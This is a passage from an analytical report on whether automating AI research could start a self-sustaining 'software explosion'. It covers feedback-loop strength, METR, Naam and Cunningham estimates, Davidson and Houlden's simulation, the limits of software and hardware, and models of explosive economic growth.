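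Revenue is misleading for a different reason. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that the combined revenue of leading AI companies other than Google grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing about 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic about 10-fold. As Anthropic's share of the total rose, the total grew faster, even if neither company's growth rate increased. An industry-wide measure of AI capability could mislead in the same way when a faster-improving company takes the lead.

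### When a loop sustains itself

A company can double its pace without starting an explosion. In the model of Cunningham and colleagues, whether the acceleration sustains itself depends on the product of the effects around the feedback loop. The numbers in this example are invented:

1. AI that is 1% more capable raises effective research effort by 0.5%.
2. Each 1% of extra effort eventually makes algorithms 1.2% better.
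3. Each 1% improvement in algorithms makes AI 1% more capable.

The strength of the loop is 0.5 × 1.2 × 1, or 0.6. An initial improvement of 1% leads to a further 0.6%, then 0.36%, and so on, for a total of 2.5%. Each round adds less than the last. If AI became twice as helpful to researchers, the 0.5 would rise to 1 and the strength of the loop to 1.2. Each round would then add more than the last, and the acceleration would sustain itself.

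The condition matches the earlier one for full automation. If AI does all the research and its effective workforce grows in proportion to software quality, the strength of the loop on fixed compute is r. Before full automation, the loop is weaker because people still do much of the work.

Cunningham and colleagues combined existing estimates for the different parts of the loop. Their rough calculation suggested that the loop was too weak to sustain an acceleration, though they thought it was getting stronger. One would expect this if AI is taking over more of the research, because each improvement in AI then has a larger effect on the next.

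Two of the nine economists, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, described the calculation in a note for METR as very loose and a first draft. The most uncertain part is how much improvements in AI speed up algorithmic progress. They could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration, because they did not find overwhelming evidence for any of the bottlenecks they considered. These included data, experiments, and the possibility that AI gets better at AI research but not at much else.

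They also avoid using "recursive self-improvement" as a technical term because people use it so differently. Some apply it whenever AI helps build better AI, while others reserve it for fully autonomous growth or for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. A company that announces recursive self-improvement has begun and a sceptic who denies it may therefore agree on all the facts.

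### Naam's estimate

The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam gave a more sceptical estimate in a September 2026 guest post on the blog Noahpinion. He calculated that the feedback loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. To be self-sustaining, a 1% improvement would have to lead to at least another 1% in the next round, so his estimate implies that it currently leads to only about 0.1% to 0.2%.

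Naam accepts that AI already helps improve itself, and he expects it to do so autonomously eventually. But he thinks even fully autonomous self-improvement would face diminishing returns and not lead to runaway progress without a major conceptual breakthrough. He expects AI to become superhuman mainly where computers can check the answers, as in formal mathematics.

Much of the evidence he cites comes from OpenAI's data on its own research tasks. On tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, OpenAI's models succeeded without human help 86% of the time. Naam put the task length at which they succeeded 80% of the time at about 15 minutes, both for January to July 2026 as a whole and for July alone. Benchmarks suggest much longer times:

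| Measure of task length at 80% success | Length | Compared with OpenAI's research tasks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's research tasks | 15 minutes | |
| METR's tests, Mythos Preview | 3 hours | 12 times |
| Epoch AI's rule of thumb, GPT-5.6 Sol | 4 hours | 16 times |
| Forecast for July 2026 in *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress | 11 hours | 44 times |

The gap is a good reason not to treat a benchmark result as a forecast of what AI can do in a research group, but it is weaker evidence about the strength of the loop. Naam warns that the tasks are different. OpenAI's measure also counts a task against the AI if a person had to step in, even if the AI did nearly all the work and saved that person hours. METR found that AI was speeding up Anthropic mainly by assisting people, so a measure of unaided work can miss most of the benefit.

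The comparison over time could also miss improvements in the models, because staff may give better models harder or vaguer tasks of the same length, which would keep the measured length flat. OpenAI's data ended in July, before the company released GPT-6 Astra.

The same data can seem to support opposite conclusions about *AI 2027*. Naam is judging how long AI can work alone, and thinks that OpenAI's 15 minutes shows reality lagging far behind the scenario. Thezvi is judging how quickly a company is progressing, and thinks that METR's doubling puts reality several months ahead.

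Any estimate of the loop's strength also depends on measuring AI's ability consistently. Suppose an index rises from 150 to 155, or about 3%, while the length of tasks AI can complete doubles. If research goes 10% faster as a result, AI's effect on research looks strong relative to the 3% rise but weak relative to the doubling. By one calculation, the two estimates of this effect differ by a factor of about 21. The difference cancels out if research's effect on AI is measured on the same scale, because that effect changes by the same factor in the opposite direction. But an estimate that takes one effect from index scores and the other from task lengths could easily be wrong by more than the factor of 5 to 10 that Naam thinks is missing.

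### What METR's finding changes

The estimates of Naam and of Cunningham and colleagues appeared before METR's assessment, which allows a rough check. Suppose growing compute and hiring would keep AI improving at a steady pace by themselves. If each improvement leads to further ones in proportion to the strength of the loop, the total is:

pace with feedback = pace without feedback ÷ (1 − strength of the loop)

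The formula holds only when the strength is below 1. The table applies it to METR's central estimate and to the two values that would not have surprised METR, assuming in each case that AI caused 80% of the acceleration. The results are the author's own calculations.

| Pace compared with before October 2025 | Speed-up from AI alone | Implied strength of the loop | How much stronger it must become |
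|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 5.4 times |
| 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 2.6 times |
| 3 | 2.1 | 0.5 | 1.9 times |

METR's central estimate therefore fits badly with Naam's, which would imply that AI makes progress only 1.1 to 1.25 times as fast as it would be without AI. The lowest pace in the table is still compatible with his estimate. The table fits better with the account of Cunningham and colleagues, since every loop strength it lists would be too weak for the loop to sustain itself. A rise in the company's pace is also consistent with their view that the loop is getting stronger.

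This check is too rough to settle the question. If AI tools suddenly became much more useful in 2026, they could have caused a burst of progress that will fade as researchers use up the easier improvements, so the table would overstate the loop's strength. It would understate that strength if recent tools had not yet had their full effect on new models. Even a loop that had already passed the threshold would at some point run at only twice the old pace.

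Telling a weak feedback loop from a self-sustaining one would take a series of estimates of the pace of progress, not just one. If compute and staff kept growing at their usual rates, progress would settle at a faster, steady pace under a weak loop but keep speeding up under a self-sustaining one. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months and considered even faster acceleration a serious risk. However, it was not confident in its conclusion, and its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more information.

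The important case for progress through software alone is a company whose compute and staff stop growing. There, a loop with a strength of 0.4 would make each improvement lead to a smaller one, and progress would slow down. Anthropic's doubled pace depended on AI, but the company was also still adding chips and people.

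## How large a software explosion could be before hardware and physical limits stop it

Even a feedback loop strong enough to sustain itself would weaken eventually. The strength of the loop after full automation, on fixed hardware, is called r, and progress accelerates only while r is above 1. If r never fell, the growth formula would imply infinitely good software, which no real chip could run. Davidson and Houlden give the example of a basic calculator, which will never match the performance of a top human expert, whatever software it runs. So r must eventually fall below 1, and the size of an explosion depends on how much progress happens before then.

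### Four guesses and a simulation

In August 2025, Davidson and Houlden simulated what happens after a company fully automates its AI research. They assumed that 30 AI systems would replace each human researcher, each as capable as that person and thinking 30 times as fast, which makes 900 times as much research labour. The company adds no chips after that, and it never pauses to check whether its new systems are safe. The results depend on four numbers, which the simulation draws at random from these ranges:

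| Assumption | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up in software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| r just after full automation | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the limits of software, in years of AI progress at the recent pace | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Effect of parallel labour on the pace, *p* | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The last number, *p*, is the penalty for parallel work. Doubling the workforce multiplies the pace of progress by 2^*p*. At the median estimate of *p*, that adds only about 23%, because researchers duplicate each other's work and their experiments must share a fixed stock of chips.

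Several rough methods gave higher figures for the initial speed-up than Davidson and Houlden's median of 8. Five AI researchers surveyed thought this much extra labour would make overall AI progress 2 to 20 times as fast, with an average estimate of 5. Since software accounts for about half of recent progress, that implies software progress would be ten times as fast. A simple economic formula gave 15. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower number partly because weaker AI systems would already have found many of the easier improvements.

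Each run of the simulation then works as follows:

1. Software quality had been doubling every three months. With an initial speed-up of 8, the first doubling after full automation takes about 11 days.
2. The length of the next doubling follows from r and *p*:

   next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(*p* × (1/r − 1))

3. After each doubling, r falls by a fixed amount, which is set so that r reaches zero at the limits of software.
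4. The calculation repeats with the new r.

At the median values, the second doubling takes about 3% less time than the first. The author calculates that r falls to 1 once software has covered a sixth of the distance to its limits, which is about a 70-fold gain in effective compute. Software keeps improving after that, but more and more slowly. If r starts at 3.6, the second doubling takes 14% less time than the first, and progress keeps accelerating for almost three quarters of the distance. If r starts at 0.4, the second doubling takes 37% longer than the first, and progress never accelerates.

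### Three years of progress in one

The table shows how often the simulation squeezed a given amount of AI progress into a short time.

| Amount of progress, at the recent pace | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years | 18% | 12% |

Davidson and Houlden round the results for one year to 60% and 20% and warn against taking the exact numbers seriously. Three years of progress separated GPT-2 from ChatGPT, and another three separated ChatGPT from OpenAI's reasoning model o3. Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so three years of progress is about a 1,000-fold increase. Davidson's more demanding definition of an explosion is a 100,000-fold gain in less than a year, which is equivalent to five years of progress at the recent rate.

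The 57% figure would be nearly the same if the pace of software progress jumped after full automation and then held steady. Three years of progress in one year requires software to improve six times as fast as before, because compute no longer contributes its half. By the author's calculation, the assumed range gives about a 60% chance that the initial speed-up is above six. A steady pace would also give ten years of progress in one year about 17% of the time, close to the simulated 18%. The results are similar because acceleration in some runs roughly offsets slowing in others.

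Whether the pace stays steady matters much more for sudden bursts. A steady pace would produce three years of progress in four months only about 21% of the time, half as often as in the simulation, and it could never produce ten years of progress in that time.

Davidson and Houlden did not rank their assumptions by importance. The next table, calculated for this report, shows how much progress the first year would bring if one assumption changed and the others stayed at their medians. A year of AI progress here means eight software doublings. With every assumption at its median, the first year would bring roughly 4.3 years of progress.

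| Assumption that changes | Years of progress at its low value | Years of progress at its high value |
|---|---|---|
| r just after full automation | 1.0 | 11 |
| Initial speed-up | 1.1 | 6.5 |
| Distance to the limits | 3.3 | 5.1 |
| Effect of parallel labour | 4.2 | 4.4 |

Progress in the first year depends most on r, then on the initial speed-up. It depends less on the distance to the limits, but that distance determines how much progress is possible in total.

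The simulation also assumes that the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute is exactly 1. If it were slightly lower, with a ρ of −0.2 and equal weights, the author calculates that 900 times the labour would raise research input only about 10-fold instead of 30-fold. An explosion would then start more slowly and, because of the ceiling on research input, end sooner.

Another version of the simulation lets AI take over research gradually, so some of the speed-up comes before full automation. It gives a 59% chance of three years of progress in one year, and a 32% chance of ten years of progress in one year. The chance of ten years is much higher than in the previous version, probably because this version starts with a higher r and assumes the limits are further away.

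### Using the brain to estimate the limits

Davidson and Houlden are least sure about the distance to the limits of software. They estimated it by comparing AI training with human learning. If the brain does about 10¹⁵ calculations a second, 30 years of learning takes about 10²⁴ calculations. They assumed that training the first fully automated researcher would take 10²⁸, so the AI would need 10,000 times as much computation as a human expert to reach the same level. Allowing for uncertainty in both numbers, they put the gap between 100-fold and a million-fold.

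The brain is not a perfect learner either, so they also estimated how much better than human learning AI training could become.

| Possible improvement on human learning | Gain in efficiency |
|---|---|
| Far more data for the size of the network | 10 to 100,000 times |
| More of the data relevant to the job | 3 to 10 times |
| Better teaching material | 3 to 300 times |
| No biological constraints on the network | 3 to 100 times |
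| Combining the traits behind the best human minds | 3 to 10 times |
| A better learning algorithm | 3 to 30 times |
| Better coordination between copies | 3 to 10 times |

Together, these gains multiply to between 10⁴ and 10¹⁴. Davidson and Houlden thought the upper figure extremely high and suspected they had counted some gains twice, so they reduced it to 10¹⁰. With the gap between AI and the brain included, software could become 10⁶ to 10¹⁶ times as efficient. At a tenfold gain a year, that is 6 to 16 years of progress.

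The largest item in the table is also one of the most doubtful. It comes from the Chinchilla study, which suggests training a language model on about 20 tokens for every parameter. A brain has roughly 10¹⁴ connections but takes in only about a billion pieces of data in 30 years, assuming it processes one per second. By the Chinchilla rule, a much smaller network with more data could learn as much using far less computation. But the rule describes language models, and nobody knows whether it holds for brains. The smaller network would also need more data, so this approach does not help if AI developers are short of data.

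Past efficiency gains are another reason for caution. Epoch AI found that the compute needed to match GPT-2 had fallen 100-fold in three years, but Davidson and Houlden report no examples of much larger gains. Reaching even their nearest limit would take a gain 10,000 times larger than that 100-fold one. However, they are asking how much more capable a system could become with the same training compute, not how far the compute needed to train today's systems could fall. The second kind of gain probably runs out sooner.

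### What could stop progress early

An explosion could also stall well before software reached the theoretical best for existing chips. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord lists several limits on progress, three of which could cause this.

A weakness in the AI that starts a software explosion could limit how large the explosion gets. For example, if the first automated researchers could not tell a promising idea from a dead end, they might never build a successor that could. A lack of training data could also limit the explosion by leaving a very intelligent system unable to learn certain skills, mainly outside AI research.

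Neural networks could also reach their limit as an approach. Even the best possible one might be far worse than some other kind of program on the same chips. This would stop progress only if automated researchers failed to find a better approach, which could happen because researchers that are good at improving neural networks may not be good at replacing them.

Ord's other ceilings are further away, and none is likely to end an explosion that lasts only a few months. The best possible silicon chip may use energy and materials much less efficiently than physics allows, but a company with a fixed stock of chips cannot exploit that gap. Even with perfect algorithms and hardware, intelligence would depend on the available resources, which in our solar system include only one star. Intelligence itself also has limits, since a perfect reasoner would still need experiments and could not predict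 every chaotic system.

How abruptly progress stops depends on how a ceiling slows it. Ord illustrates this with the formula for logistic growth:

dA/dt = kA − kA²/K

Here *A* is the ability of AI systems, *K* is the ceiling and *k* is the initial growth rate. The growth rate is 99% of *k* when *A* is 1% of *K*, 90% when *A* is 10% of *K*, and 50% when *A* is 50% of *K*. If ability grows many thousandfold, almost all of the slowdown comes at the very end.

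In Davidson and Houlden's simulation, r falls from the start and has halved by the time software is halfway to its limits, counting in factors of ten. They acknowledge that returns might instead get worse much earlier, if further gains required huge experiments, or hold up until software was within a factor of ten of its limits. In the second case, an explosion would be larger than the simulation suggests and would slow down with less warning.

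### From software to chips

When software gains dwindled, the company could move its huge digital workforce to hardware research. Returns to research have been much higher in hardware than in software, with an r of roughly 5 to 7 in Davidson's earlier estimates, but someone has to manufacture every hardware improvement.

Chip design would probably speed up first, because AI can do much of it on computers and existing factories can make many of the new chips. Suppose a new chip takes 12 months to design and another 6 to produce in bulk. If AI cut the design time to one month, the total would fall from 18 months to 7, but faster design could not bring it below 6.

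Improving production takes longer. Epoch AI estimates that upgrading a chip factory or building a power plant or a very large data centre takes about two years or more.

Robots could eventually do more of this construction, but companies would first need to build them in existing factories. AI might also find much faster ways to build, since some of today's delays come from how people organise the work. It seems less likely to shorten the wait for a permit or a grid connection unless the rules change.

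These delays are long compared with a software-driven explosion. The author calculates that two years after full automation, software progress in the simulation's median case has slowed to about one and a half times its old pace. A data centre that took two years to build would therefore open after most of the acceleration was over, even if work began on the day of full automation.

Companies would keep receiving hardware they had already ordered during a software explosion. If the explosion lasted a year, the world's stock of AI computing power would more than triple at its recent growth rate. Growth in compute accounts for half of recent progress in Davidson and Houlden's simulation, so that year's growth would directly add about half a year of progress. The extra chips would also allow more experiments, which could make the software gains larger.

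### When two weak loops make a strong one

Software and hardware can also reinforce each other. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which research in one sector makes research in others more productive. Better chips let companies run more AI researchers, who can then improve both software and chips. A richer economy can also pay for more chips and more research. Growth becomes explosive when these feedback loops together are strong enough to overcome the rising difficulty of finding new ideas.

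A simplified example, which is the author's own, shows how two loops can succeed together when each would fail alone. Suppose AI does all software research and r for software is 0.7. AI also does 5% of hardware research, people do the rest, and r for hardware is 7. Spending on chips stays constant. If the AI workforce grows by 1%:

1. Software research effort grows by 1%, which eventually makes software 0.7% better.
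2. Hardware research effort grows by only 0.05%, because AI does a twentieth of the work. With an r of 7, computing eventually becomes 0.35% cheaper.
3. The company can therefore run about 1.05% more AI researchers for the same money.

When software and hardware improve together, each round of growth is slightly larger than the last, so progress accelerates. Software alone would have a loop strength of 0.7 and hardware alone 0.35, so growth from either one alone would fade. If r for hardware were 5 instead of 7, the combined strength would be 0.95, just below the threshold for acceleration. The financial loop might then make up the difference, since a growing economy would spend more on chips.

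Whether growth would be explosive in the full model depends on three things: labour's share of income, how quickly research gets harder in each field, and the share of tasks that AI performs in each sector. In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, Davidson and colleagues calculate that automating 13% of tasks in every sector would make growth in this model explosive, while automating 8% would only double the long-run growth rate. The effect rises steeply near the threshold because each improvement then leads to another of almost the same size. Automating a task in hardware research has several times the effect of automating one in the production of ordinary goods and services.

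In one simulation, AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors, and output in the model reaches infinity within six years. Davidson and colleagues note that an explosion could take many decades if the feedback loops are only just strong enough to produce one.

The 13% threshold is so low partly because the model assumes that AI labour can make up for a shortage of human work on other tasks. Davidson and colleagues find that fast enough automation could overcome such shortages, but their six-year simulation does not include them. They say physical constraints on building compute could also slow growth.

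The simulation also begins with software research fully automated. If a software-driven explosion had stalled by then, a small amount of automation in chip-making and other industries could make progress accelerate again, but each round would have to wait for new chips.
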